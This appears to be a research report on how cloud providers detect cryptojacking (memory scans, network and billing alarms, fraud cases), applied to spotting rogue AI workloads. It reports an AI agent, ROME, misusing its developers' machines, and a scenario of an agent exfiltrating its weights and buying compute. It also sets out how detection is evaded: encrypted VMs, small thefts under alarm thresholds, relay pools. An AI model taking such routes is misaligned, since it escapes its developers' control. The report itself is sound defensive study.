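# Detecting cryptojacking and cloud abuse as a precedent for detecting rogue AI workloads

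## Stolen computing power and what a cloud provider can see

Cryptojacking is the mining of cryptocurrency on someone else's computers without permission. It is the best-known form of compute hijacking, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1496.001 Compute Hijacking Mappings* defines broadly enough to cover any resource-intensive work on a co-opted system. Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, are frequent targets, and they and security firms have built many tools to detect the abuse. Those tools may also help with the newer problem of rogue AI. A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it, here by running or training models on computers nobody gave it for that purpose. Like a cryptojacker, it would need processors it has no right to use, and the company that owns them might be able to notice.

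### What a cloud rents out

The basic product is the virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. One physical server can run many of them, and a program called the hypervisor divides the server's processor, memory and network among them. A customer opens an account, picks a machine type and a region (roughly, which data centre), and can start as many machines as the account's quota allows. Machines with graphics processors, or GPUs, cost more. These chips do many simple calculations at once, which suits both mining and AI.

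Providers also sell access to hosted models, which are finished AI models running on the provider's own machines. The customer sends text to the model and pays for the amount processed. Running a finished model to produce output is called inference. Training happens earlier, usually takes much more computation, and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Customers can ordinarily use a hosted model only for inference, but they can use a rented GPU for both.

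### Why stolen computing turns into money

Anyone who controls a cloud account can start machines at the owner's expense. Computing time can't be stored, but a thief can turn it into money by mining cryptocurrency, because the network pays whoever does the calculation, regardless of who owns the machine. Trend Micro, a security vendor, notes that even a few hours on a victim's machine can yield a profit, whereas crimes built on stolen information usually take longer to pay. Mining is also less risky for the criminal than ransomware, which draws police attention when it hits a hospital.

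Mining in the cloud makes little sense for anyone who pays the bill. In a 2023 account of attacks on its customers, Microsoft calls it financially unviable on either ordinary processors or GPUs, and reports attacks that ran up more than $300,000 in fees. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) reports that Lang's employer, the security firm Sysdig, traced about $8,100 of the cryptocurrency Monero to a group called TeamTNT and estimated that mining it had cost the victims $430,000, or $53 for every dollar earned. To estimate the victims' costs, Sysdig mined on test machines in Amazon's cloud, found that one coin cost roughly $11,000 to produce, and multiplied by the 40 or so coins it had traced. A coin sold for about $200 at April 2022 prices. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, a paying customer would still spend more than $5 for every dollar earned. Few honest customers therefore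 have a reason to mine in a cloud, so defenders can treat mining itself as suspicious.

Mining on stolen cloud accounts is also common and quick. Smith and Peacock (2023), in *New Cryptomining Protection Program offers $1 million for costly cryptomining attacks*, cite a 2022 Google finding that 65% of compromised cloud accounts had mining on them. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes intruders installing miners within about 48 hours of the public disclosure of a flaw in a popular web framework. Thieves now also profit by using stolen credentials to run hosted language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

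### How mining works

A cryptocurrency records its transactions in a chain of blocks. In a proof-of-work currency, whoever first solves a puzzle gets to add the next block. The puzzle uses a hash function, H, which turns any input into a number of fixed length. A tiny change in the input gives an unrelated output, so the only practical way to find an output with a required property is to keep trying different inputs.

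The miner assembles a block header h, which contains the hash of the previous block, a timestamp and a digest of the new transactions. It adds a counter n, the nonce, and computes H(h, n). If the result is no greater than the network's difficulty target T, the block is valid and the miner collects the reward. Otherwise the miner raises n by one and tries again. With a 256-bit hash, each attempt has about a T/2²⁵⁶ chance of success. *SoK*, a survey of cryptojacking malware by Tekiner, Acar and colleagues (2021), explains that the chance of winning is therefore proportional to the number of hashes per second. A mining machine repeats this one short routine for as long as it can, which is the important fact for detection.

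A single machine might wait years for a reward, so miners join pools, whose operators hand out the work and share the proceeds. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence on a hijacked machine. The mining program connects to the pool, gives the thief's wallet address and fetches a task. It hashes until it finds a valid result, sends that back and fetches another task. Pools generally accept results that meet an easier target than the network's, because frequent reports let the operator measure each member's contribution. The traffic is small but continues as long as the mining does.

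The coin a thief mines depends on the machine. On ordinary servers, thieves usually mine Monero. Tekiner and colleagues note that its hash function favours general-purpose processors over specialised mining chips, and that its design conceals who paid whom. Thieves who can create new machines often want GPUs instead. Microsoft lists three Nvidia models, the T4, the V100 and the A100, as the most abused, and in its comparison the A100 mined an offshoot of Ethereum about seven times as fast as the T4. The A100 is also a standard AI chip. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on a single A100. A sudden order for such chips could therefore come from a miner or from someone with a model to run.

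### Four vantage points

A cloud provider can look for abuse in billing records, account logs, network traffic, the virtual machine, and the hardware it runs on.

The account log records each request to create, change or delete a machine, along with the user who made it, the time, the machine type and the region. The bill shows the cost. Microsoft found that thieves' orders seldom resemble the customer's own. In one attack the intruder worked through region after region within three hours, using accounts that had never created a machine, and ordered GPUs for an organisation that had never used any. Some intruders raised the victim's quota as much as a month before they deployed anything, which gave attentive defenders a long warning. Anomaly detection flags such departures from an account's or machine's usual behaviour. It needs no access to the customer's data, and it can work before mining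 begins. But an order does not reveal its purpose, and an honest team starting a large project may place a very similar one. Some thieves also transfer the victim's subscription, the unit that holds the machines and their charges, to an organisation they control. Part of the log then accumulates there, where the victim cannot see it.

Network records show which addresses exchanged data, when and how much. Providers can also log the lookups that turn a domain name into an address. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, checks both in its threat-detection service GuardDuty, and one of the alerts in AWS's *GuardDuty finding types* is triggered when a machine looks up a name associated with cryptocurrency. This is signature detection, which matches code, memory or traffic against known patterns of abuse. Microsoft regards a connection from a virtual machine to any mining pool as a strong indication of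 compromise. Address matching works only if the address is already on a list. Lang describes how TeamTNT set up its own relay servers, so that the hijacked machines connected only to the relay, which connected to the pool. Defenders then have to rely on the timing of the traffic.

The data inside a machine includes its running programs, their files and memory, and the system calls they use to request services from the operating system. To see this data, a provider usually needs the customer to install an agent (a small monitoring program), although Google also scans memory from outside without one. This data can locate the source of suspicious activity more precisely. An alert listed in AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* identifies which process on a machine contacted a cryptocurrency-related address, whereas a network log would identify only the machine.

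Heavy processor use is a poor sign of cryptojacking, though it is the one most people would think of. Park and colleagues ran miners from two well-known families beside web servers and databases under a realistic load, and capped the miners' processor use, as thieves do. The miners then used about as much of the processor as the legitimate programs, or less. One of them also changed its process number every few seconds, which defeats attempts to stop it by hand. The researchers' own detector uses patterns of system calls instead. But an intruder with full control of a machine may be able to switch off any monitoring software inside it.

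The hardware is harder for an intruder to reach. Processors contain hardware counters, which record low-level events such as cache misses, when data is not in the chip's fast local memory. A routine that repeats endlessly leaves a regular pattern in these counts. *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) describes MineGuard, a tool that uses such patterns to judge whether a virtual machine in a cloud is mining. Providers also collect telemetry, the routine measurements of a machine's utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. They can take many of these readings without opening the customer's files. Providers learn what kind of calculation is under way, but not who ordered it or whether it was authorised.

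### Who the abuser is, and whose permission is missing

The usefulness of each vantage point depends on how the abuser got in. A thief takes over somebody else's account, often with a leaked password. In nearly all the cases Microsoft investigated, the account had no second login step. In later campaigns against its Azure cloud, Microsoft saw intruders exploit poorly secured student and pay-as-you-go accounts. When a thief starts a burst of new machines, it stands out against the real owner's history.

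A fraudulent customer has no such history for the provider to compare new activity against. They open an account, perhaps under a false name, and use free trials or never pay. Microsoft still thinks a provider may be able to catch trial abuse, and considers mining in a hijacked account harder to detect because the activity comes from a legitimate user's login.

Insiders and programs already on a machine can also mine. Tekiner and colleagues mention several scientists at a Russian nuclear weapons centre who were arrested for putting miners on its servers. An outsider who gets into a running server through a software flaw is in much the same position. No new machine appears in the account log, and the bill may not change if the customer was already paying for the server. Such entries are frequent. Google Cloud attributed 44.5% of initial intrusions in the second half of 2025 to flaws in customers'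 third-party software and 27.2% to weak or absent credentials, though its figures cover only a subset of the activity it observed. AI infrastructure is vulnerable in the same way. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, reported that intruders had taken over gateways to Amazon's hosted-model service and used them for mining.

Work on a cloud account can be "unauthorized" in three senses. The account holder may not have permitted it, as when a thief mines cryptocurrency on a company's account. The provider may not have permitted it, as when a customer obtains machines by fraud. In that case the account holder is the abuser and will not complain. Or the AI developer responsible for a system may not have permitted it, even though the account is genuine and the bill is paid. Only this third sense fits what METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February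 to March 2026)* (2026) calls a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

Detecting a type of work does not show whether the customer authorised it. AWS's *Why did I receive a GuardDuty CryptoCurrency:EC2/BitcoinTool.B!DNS finding type* says the alert may be expected for customers who use a machine for cryptocurrency or blockchain activity, and advises them to suppress it. Google Cloud asks customers to plan how they will distinguish legitimate heavy computing from mining, for example by tagging the projects that are meant to do heavy computing. In both cases, only the customer can say whether the work is authorised.

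### How a rogue AI could get computing

A rogue AI could steal computing power, pay for it, or use the machines it already runs on. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI, describes a hypothetical scenario that includes all three. An agent inside an AI laboratory first obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate. It then uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to an outside cloud, and later pays for more machines from cryptocurrency accounts funded by bounties for reporting software flaws.

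Each route makes the AI resemble a familiar kind of abuser. An AI using stolen credentials resembles an account thief, and the account owner's history and bill can expose it. Current models are capable of this kind of theft. In tests, Air and colleagues had models break into deliberately weak machines and set up working copies there. An AI that pays may resemble a fraudulent customer, but if it pays in full and on time, there may be no victim to dispute a charge. An AI that uses its own developer's machines is an insider, and the provider may notice nothing wrong, because the developer's account is supposed to run AI there.

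Bollinger and colleagues add a variant in which the agent never moves its weights but buys inference from commercial providers, where it can get access under a pseudonym. This would leave traces in request patterns and unusual inference costs. They note that much of the most informative evidence is private, including records of how a laboratory allocates computing power and how its systems call one another.

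### Measuring a detector

How well a detector works depends on three quantities. The detection rate, d, is the share of abusive workloads that it flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of innocent workloads that it flags. The base rate, b, is the share of all workloads that are abusive.

Out of N workloads, bN are abusive, and the detector flags dbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are innocent, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision, the share of flagged workloads that are in fact abusive, is therefore

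precision = db / (db + f(1 − b)).

When the target is rare, precision falls even with a good detector, because true alarms shrink in proportion to b while false alarms stay close to f. This relation is sometimes easier to use in terms of odds. Before the test, the odds that a workload is abusive are b/(1 − b), and a flag multiplies them by d/f.

Park and colleagues tested their detector on 123 real samples of mining malware and report F1-scores of 96.12% and 92.26% for its two stages. An F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it depends on b. In a laboratory, the researchers set b by choosing the mix of miners and legitimate programs, so the score does not carry over to a cloud with a different mix. The separate values of d and f may carry over if the miners and legitimate programs in the test resemble those in the cloud.

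## Google's scan of virtual machine memory for mining software

Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection looks for miners by reading the memory of customers' virtual machines while they run. It is part of Security Command Center, a security product for Google's cloud customers. Google released a public preview in February 2022 and the full version in July. Peacock described the service in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* as the first of its kind from a major cloud provider. Google has since turned the scan on by default for new customers of Security Command Center's Premium tier.

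### How a scan works

The scan runs in the hypervisor, which can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on the server. Google Cloud scans each machine immediately after its creation and every 30 minutes after that. The scan doesn't pause the machine or use any of its processor time.

One method is hash matching. Computers divide memory into fixed-size blocks called pages, often 4 kilobytes each. When a program starts, the operating system loads its instructions from a file into pages, so two machines running the same version of a miner will usually have many identical pages. Google hashes the pages and compares the results with hashes from known miners. A sample alert in Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* identifies version 6.12.2 of XMRig, a widely used miner, and gives the percentage of pages that matched. Google lists 70 named programs that can trigger such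 an alert, plus a generic label for miners it can't identify.

Renaming a miner does not defeat hash matching, because the contents of its pages stay the same. But changing a single byte changes a page's hash, and a thief who recompiles the miner with different settings may change most of its pages.

Google's other method, pattern matching, is less sensitive to such changes. It uses rules written in YARA, a common format for describing the byte sequences that identify malicious software. Of the ten rules Google lists, some match a particular program, such as XMRig, and others match a mining routine that many programs share. The patterns include proof-of-work constants, fixed numbers used in the puzzle calculation. A thief can't replace these numbers, because the miner would compute the wrong hashes and the pool would reject its work. A thief could perhaps store them in scrambled form and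 restore them only when needed, though this would probably slow the mining.

Some of these patterns could also occur in software that doesn't mine. One rule looks for the combination of Blake2 and AES, two general-purpose cryptographic algorithms, and two others look for scrypt, which programmers also use to protect stored passwords. Google Cloud tells customers in *Execution*, its guidance on pattern alerts, to contact the machine's owner and confirm that the program is a miner. Even a confirmed miner may be legitimate, since Google Cloud permits mining with its prior written approval.

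Google says the scan also uses the names of running applications, the processor use of each process, hardware counters, and information about the machine code that the processor has executed. It does not explain how it combines these inputs with the hashes and patterns. Researchers have built mining detectors from hardware counters alone, whereas Google's scan uses them alongside the other inputs. Google does not list GPU memory as an input. The scan can still find miners that use GPUs, several of which Google names, because the program that sends work to the GPU sits in ordinary memory.

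### Why Google looks from outside

An intruder with full control of a machine can switch off a monitoring agent or alter the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that the agent receives false information. For example, the agent might request a list of running processes and get one that omits the miner. Malicious software that tampers with the kernel in this way is called a kernel-mode rootkit.

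Google's scan reads the virtual machine's memory directly, without relying on the customer's operating system. To disable the scan, an intruder would have to break out of the virtual machine and into the hypervisor, which is much harder than taking over the virtual machine alone. Peacock adds that a security agent is one more program for an intruder to attack.

The same service also looks for rootkits, which can hide a miner by deleting it from the kernel's list of all processes. The miner still has to stay in a separate queue of processes due for processor time, or it will never run. One of Google's checks therefore raises an alert when a process is in the queue but missing from the list.

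Scanning from outside the virtual machine also makes it harder to tell which process a page of memory belongs to. The hypervisor can read only raw bytes, so Google has to know how the kernel arranges its data to work this out. It can do so for the major Linux distributions, but if a customer has built their own kernel, an alert about a miner may not include the process name. One customer described a similar problem on the Google Cloud Community forum with rootkit alerts, which came from a preview feature and not from the mining rules. The customer complained of numerous alerts with too little detail to separate real threats from false alarms, and a respondent acknowledged that the service could not yet identify which application had changed the kernel.

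The scans could also miss a miner that runs only between them. For example, a machine could download a miner just after its first scan and shut down within half an hour. One such run would earn very little, so a thief would have to repeat it on many machines, and the account log would record each new machine.

### Matching network traffic

Google pairs the memory scan with a companion service, Event Threat Detection, which searches logs of connections and domain-name lookups for addresses known to belong to mining operations. Customers have to turn on lookup logging themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices*. Google appears to put less weight on the network evidence. The sample alert in Google Cloud's *Malware*, a reference page on mining addresses, has low severity, whereas memory matches have high severity by default.

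Lists of pool addresses go out of date because pools often change their addresses, and private pools may never be listed, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptoCatch*. Defenders can instead look for the mining protocol, the set of messages that miners and pools exchange. Most use Stratum, which consists of short, structured text messages. Recabarren and Carbunar (2017), in *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol*, exploited its lack of encryption to infer miners' earnings from their traffic. The lack of encryption also lets defenders search traffic for commands such as "mining.subscribe". But most pools now offer encrypted connections, on which this search finds nothing.

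Encryption does not hide the size and timing of mining packets. Shi and colleagues found that more than half of mining packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than a tenth of ordinary packets. Their detector, CryptoCatch, examines packets in groups of ten and flags connections that resemble mining. It then contacts the suspicious address, poses as a miner and checks whether the server replies as a pool would. In a test of this second step, 147 of 149 pool addresses gave a recognisable reply.

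They also tested the whole system on six hours of encrypted traffic from a campus network. Of 28,074 connections, 150 were mining. At its more sensitive setting, the first step flagged 132 of these, a detection rate of 88%, with a false-alarm rate of 3.85%. That sounds low, but there were 27,924 innocent connections, so it means about 1,075 false alarms. Precision was therefore

132 / (132 + 1,075) ≈ 11%.

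The same two rates would have given a precision of about 96% if the test had contained equal numbers of mining and non-mining connections. The second step removed every false alarm in the test and kept all 132 true ones. This worked because a mining pool will usually respond to an unknown client that uses its protocol. A pool can refuse, however, and the two addresses that failed the earlier trial seem to have ignored clients without a registered key. An attacker could also send the traffic through an encrypted tunnel, which might disguise both its pattern and its destination.

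Shi and colleagues acknowledge that CryptoCatch cannot distinguish researchers who mine for their work from people who mine without permission. Network alerts can still be a useful starting point for an investigation. Alerts about traffic that resembled mining helped expose ROME, an AI agent that misused its developers' machines during training.

### Machines the scan does not cover

Google documents three main gaps in the memory scan. Its coverage of Windows miners is limited, it does not support machines with Arm processors, and it cannot scan Confidential VMs, which encrypt their memory.

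The first two gaps probably exist because signatures take work to build. The sample XMRig signature is labelled for Linux on x86-64, the processor family that Intel and AMD make. The same miner compiled for Windows or for an Arm chip would have different instructions, and therefore different memory pages. Google gives no reason for leaving out Arm, but adding it might take only more signatures and some engineering.

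Confidential VMs are harder to scan because they are designed to keep the provider out. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version. A separate security processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data on its way to main memory and decrypts it on its return, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only encrypted data, or ciphertext.

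Hash matching then fails even if the miner is an exact copy of a known one. The chip encrypts each page using the machine's own key and the page's physical address. The hypervisor could hash the ciphertext, but the result would not match the hash in Google's library, which comes from the unencrypted page. A library of ciphertext hashes would not help either, because the same page encrypts differently on another machine or at another address. Pattern matching also fails, since the constants no longer appear as recognisable bytes.

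The hypervisor also loses some other sources of evidence. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts the contents of the processor's registers whenever control passes to the hypervisor, and newer AMD chips can hide the hardware counters too. On older chips, the hypervisor could still learn a little by watching the ciphertext change, because writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext. Asad and colleagues report that newer chips can block this by hiding the ciphertext.

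The provider can still observe some of the machine's activity. The hypervisor schedules the machine's work, allocates its memory and can shut it down. Records of the order, the bill and the network connections are also outside the encrypted memory, so address matching can still work.

In principle, a customer could also use attestation to prove what software a Confidential VM started with. AMD's security processor can sign a measurement of the machine's initial contents, which an outsider can then check. But the measurement does not show whether the software is harmless, and it does not cover programs loaded later. The provider would also need to know which measurements to accept. A thief would have little reason to cooperate unless the provider made attestation a condition of service.

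Google Cloud customers can choose memory encryption when they create a machine, and Google says AMD's basic version slows the machine minimally or not at all. A thief with permission to create machines could presumably choose it too. Google Cloud also offers Confidential VMs with Nvidia's H100 GPU, which is suited to AI, and Nvidia's own technology protects the data on the GPU from the hypervisor. An organisation that never uses Confidential VMs could treat an unexpected one as a warning, but many honest customers want them for good reasons, such as protecting medical records or a valuable AI model.

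### What is known about its errors

Google's documentation doesn't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the mining scan, and no independent test of it appears to be public. An outsider therefore can't calculate the scan's precision, even with a good estimate of how many machines are mining.

The only evidence about false alarms is indirect. The Record's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability* reported that Google had left the preview off by default to avoid false alarms, but Peacock presented the opt-in as a way to preserve customers' trust.

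Customers have complained about a different Google system, which looks for abuse of the cloud's terms of service and can suspend a project. According to Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ*, that system takes into account the resources most legitimate customers use, the project's past usage and the behaviour of malicious projects. Harrison (2019), in *Project repeatedly suspended*, described a hobby project whose long computations led to four suspensions for supposed mining, with Google restoring the account after each appeal. Adarsh S (2020) reported similar trouble with machine-learning jobs. Nobody has verified these complaints, and both predate the memory scan. If accurate, they suggest that a behaviour-based system can mistake legitimate heavy computing, including AI work, for mining. A scan for miners' code should make this mistake less often, because ordinary machine-learning programs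 don't need mining code.

### The million-dollar offer

In June 2023 Google introduced its Cryptomining Protection Program, under which a customer can request up to $1 million in cloud credits in any 12-month period if Google fails to detect a mining attack on their virtual machines. Smith and Peacock wrote that Google could make this offer because it had engineered detection into its infrastructure. A single attack can run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, so the offer would be expensive if Google missed many attacks on eligible customers. The offer is therefore some evidence that Google is confident in its detection.

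The conditions in Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* limit that expense considerably. Customers must subscribe to the Premium tier or the Enterprise tier, which Google plans to close in May 2027. The programme covers only Linux machines that the memory scan supports, and it excludes Confidential VMs and several other Google services that run customers' programs. Customers must also follow Google's recommended practices, which include enabling detection on all their projects and continuously monitoring an inbox for security alerts.

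Customers must file a claim within 30 days of the start of the attack. Someone who first learns of the mining from a monthly bill may have little time left. The programme does not cover the most serious detection failures, in which an attack goes unnoticed for more than 30 days. Google decides whether to grant credit and how much. The credits have no cash value and expire after 12 months.

The definition of detection is also broad. Google's responsibility ends when it sends any of a set of alerts, and some of these do not involve finding a miner. Google sends one when an account's credentials have leaked onto the code-sharing site GitHub, another when a change is made through the anonymity network Tor, and a third when a long-dormant account becomes active. The customer can claim only for costs that built up before the first alert, so if the memory scan then misses the miner for two weeks,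 Google owes nothing for those two weeks.

A successful claim would therefore mean that every relevant alert had failed or come late, and would not show how well the memory scan alone performed. Even a complete record of claims would not give a detection rate. Suppose thieves attack 100 eligible customers. If Google detects 80% of the attacks and a quarter of the 20 remaining victims file valid claims, it pays five times. If it detects 95% and all five remaining victims file valid claims, it also pays five times. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to know how many attacks took place, including those that neither Google nor the customer noticed.

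The offer gives no information about false alarms either, because Google pays nothing when it flags a legitimate program. A detector that raised an alarm on every machine would never miss a miner, so Google would never have to pay a claim. Google does have other reasons to avoid false alarms, since customers who receive too many may ignore them or cancel the service.

The programme could still help Google improve the scan. Customers who receive credits have to help Google's engineers collect evidence, which may include the miner itself and logs of what the intruder did. Google can then use this evidence to write new signatures.

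## Billing and account records: the Parks fraud and a mining campaign on Amazon's cloud

Encrypting a machine's memory defeats Google's scan, but the provider still has records of the order and the bill. These records have exposed fraudulent customers as well as thieves using other people's accounts.

### A customer who didn't pay

From January to August 2021, Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, mined cryptocurrency on machines that he rented from two cloud providers and didn't pay for. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York valued the computing he took at more than $3.5 million and the cryptocurrency he mined at nearly $1 million (*Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*). Prosecutors haven't named the providers. According to the trade publication DCD, the indictment describes one as a Seattle company that lost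 $2.5 million and the other as a Redmond company that lost more than $969,000. The locations suggest that they were Amazon and Microsoft.

Parks opened many accounts under various names, companies and email addresses, and persuaded the providers to raise his service levels. He told one of them that he was building a global online training company to teach "10,000 students simultaneously", which would have explained a need for many machines, but neither the company nor the students existed. In *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*, the same prosecutors add that he obtained deferred billing, which probably gave him more time before his balances became overdue.

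The providers asked Parks about questionable data usage and his growing unpaid balances, and he deflected their questions. The prosecutors' announcements give no dates for these inquiries. The fraud lasted about eight months, but the providers may have become suspicious long before it ended.

At least one provider also acted on its suspicions. Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* reports that, according to the indictment, Parks set up five accounts at one company. Twice, he allegedly began using a new account within a day of the company suspending the previous one for nonpayment and fraud. The company had correctly identified the abusive accounts but failed to connect the next one to the same man. Stricter identity checks might have helped.

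Federal agents arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the mining stopped. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz, leaving the amount of restitution for later.

Parks used about $3.60 of computing for every dollar he mined, far less than the $53 that Lang estimated for TeamTNT, perhaps because Parks mined Ether as well as Monero and did so when prices were high. He would still have lost about $2.5 million if he had paid his bills, so the scheme was profitable only because he left them unpaid.

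### Ten minutes from access to mining

Thieves who take over someone else's account have less time because the owner may notice. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, in which miners were running within 10 minutes of the intruder's first access. The Hacker News (2025) covered it in December.

The intruders had valid credentials with nearly the powers of an administrator, and they didn't exploit any flaw in AWS's services. GuardDuty raised alerts because the credentials were used from an unusual network and location, and the requests that followed were unusual for those accounts. The intruders checked how many machines each account's quotas allowed and sent trial requests, which test whether a user has permission to start a machine without starting one. Trial requests are free, so they never appear on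 a bill, but the account log records them. AWS suggests that organisations that don't normally use trial requests treat them as an early warning.

The orders were conspicuous. The intruders created 14 groups of virtual machines, each with a starting size of 20 and a maximum of 999, for a starting total of 280 machines if the quotas allowed it. They requested GPUs or other machine-learning hardware for some of the groups. They also created dozens of clusters on Amazon's service for running containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need. They locked their virtual machines against deletion, so victims had to remove the lock before shutting down the miners. The lock could also disrupt automatic clean-up tools.

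GuardDuty's engineers recognised the campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts. The customers could not have made this comparison, because each sees only its own log. A provider could make the same comparison to detect a rogue AI that broke into many accounts in the same way, though this would not help if the AI used only one account.

AWS calls its detection highly effective, but it doesn't report when the first alerts went out, how many customers were affected or how much they lost. The alerts could have gone out before the mining began if the first unusual login triggered them, but not if a connection to a mining pool did. The only hint of the campaign's size is that the container package with the miner had more than 100,000 downloads. A single attack could account for hundreds of these, since the intruders sometimes created more than 50 clusters, and AWS's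 sample order is for ten copies of the miner. At 500 downloads per attack, 100,000 would mean 200 attacks, but the true number could be much higher or lower, so the campaign doesn't yield a detection rate.

### How a spending alarm works

GuardDuty's alerts came from unusual logins and requests, and from connections to known mining addresses. A spending alarm uses only cost, comparing an account's recent spending with a forecast and alerting the customer if the difference exceeds a threshold. It has to wait for the billing data, which often takes a day or more to arrive.

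Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* describes a neural network that predicts the day's total from the account's past 60 days of usage. It can allow for regular patterns, such as a jump every Monday. AWS needs at least 10 days of history, and its default alarm makes a separate forecast for each service, so if a thief orders from a service the victim has never used, the alarm can't flag the spending for the first 10 days. Customers can add an alarm on the whole account's spending, but a fall in the cost of one service can then hide a rise in another.

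The threshold is a compromise between missed abuse and false alarms. Microsoft flags usage that falls outside a range around the forecast. By default, AWS sends an alert only if the excess is more than 40% of expected spending and at least $100. Smaller anomalies still appear in the customer's billing console, but somebody has to look for them there.

The delay depends on the provider. AWS runs its check about three times a day, on cost data that can be up to 24 hours old, and the default alert is a daily email. Until November 2025, it compared the current, unfinished day with complete earlier days, so a surge might not stand out until much of the day had passed. AWS (2025) replaced this with a comparison of rolling 24-hour periods. Microsoft runs its check 36 hours after the end of each day, to be sure its data is complete. A thief who starts machines just after midnight could therefore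 run them for 60 hours before the check.

Google's standard alerts arrive the next day, but Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* describes a preview feature for AI services that sends alerts within 20 to 40 minutes of use. Nambi (2026) announced it in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, together with spend caps, which block further use of an AI service within minutes after spending on it reaches a monthly limit. Neither feature yet covers Google's ordinary virtual machines. AWS's alarm excludes charges for other companies' models, such as Anthropic's Claude, so it would miss some of the bills that thieves run up through stolen model access.

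These alarms could only have limited the loss from the 2025 campaign, because the miners were running long before any billing data arrived.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company spends an average of $1,000 a day on cloud computing, with a standard deviation of $150. Its alarm goes off at three standard deviations above the average, which is

$1,000 + 3 × $150 = $1,450.

If the company's spending follows a normal distribution, ordinary variation will cross this threshold and cause a false alarm on about 0.13% of days, or roughly once every two years.

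If a thief starts machines that cost $20,000 a day, the company's daily spending rises to about $21,000, more than 14 times the threshold, and the alarm will certainly go off. The loss depends on the delay, reaching $20,000 after 24 hours and $50,000 after 60 hours.

A thief who takes only $300 a day raises average spending to $1,300, which is still below the threshold. The alarm goes off only if the company's own spending that day is above $1,150, or one standard deviation over the average. This happens on about 16% of days, so on most days the alarm misses the theft. The thief is less safe over a longer period. If each day's spending is independent of the last, the chance of at least one alarm in a week is

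1 − 0.84⁷ ≈ 70%.

But that alarm will probably show a total only a little over $1,450, and the company may assume it was just a busy day. If nobody investigates, the stolen computing becomes part of the history used for the forecast. With a 60-day history like Microsoft's, $1,300 a day would count as normal after about two months. AWS's default threshold would usually miss this theft too, because $300 is only 30% of the expected $1,000.

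A miner would earn little this way without doing the same in many accounts. At Parks's rate of return, $300 of computing a day would yield about $83, and at TeamTNT's it would yield less than $6. A rogue AI might get more out of a small theft, because $300 a day is $12.50 an hour, probably enough to rent the single A100 on which Air and colleagues ran an open-weight model. Training a large model would cost far more and be much harder to hide in an account of this size.

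Extra spending would be easier to hide in a bigger account. If a company spends $100,000 a day with the same relative variation, its standard deviation is $15,000 and its alarm goes off at $145,000. An extra $20,000 would trigger the alarm on only about 5% of days. The largest AI developers spend much more, so a rogue AI on its own developer's account could use a lot of computing without causing an unusual bill.

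### Who objects to the bill

A spending alarm doesn't show whether anyone authorised the extra spending. Google therefore asks the customer to mark each anomaly as unexpected, expected or too small to matter. In an example from Microsoft's guide, a daily cost rises from about $4.56 to $30.22. The billing records show that the increase came from a network gateway that replaced a cheaper one, but not why somebody made the change. Microsoft advises asking the people who created or use the equipment.

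This works only if the alert reaches someone who knows what the company meant to buy. Microsoft lists several reasons an alert might not arrive, including that a spam filter blocked it or that the person who set it up has lost access to the account. AWS customers can delete their alarms, and an intruder with administrator privileges could presumably do the same.

If every alarm fails, the victim may still complain when the invoice arrives. This is slow, but it needs no detection software and can expose kinds of abuse that nobody has written a signature for. It only works if the abuse adds to a bill, and when intruders use a machine the victim already owns, the main loss may be computing time. Kapko (2026), in *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree*, reports charges against two men accused of breaking into the networks of at least four American universities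 between mid-2016 and late 2019. Prosecutors allege that the men used at least one supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency, which left much of its power unavailable to its owner. Kapko doesn't report how anyone discovered this. Researchers might have complained about slow jobs, but jobs can run slowly for many innocent reasons.

In the Parks case, the providers themselves were the victims, so there was no other customer to complain. His unpaid balances gave them a reason to question him and suspend his accounts. If he had paid on time, their only evidence would have been the questionable usage, and he had a cover story for that. A provider would be in the same position with a rogue AI that paid in full. If the AI ran on its developer's account, someone at the developer would have to notice that part of the spending was for work nobody had approved.

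## Processor counters as mining detectors: laboratory results and their limits

Bills and account records show how much computing someone uses, but not what the computer is calculating. Hardware counters can give some evidence of the calculation itself. Researchers have reported almost perfect detection of mining with these counters in the laboratory, but others have found serious faults in how security researchers use them.

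### What the counters record

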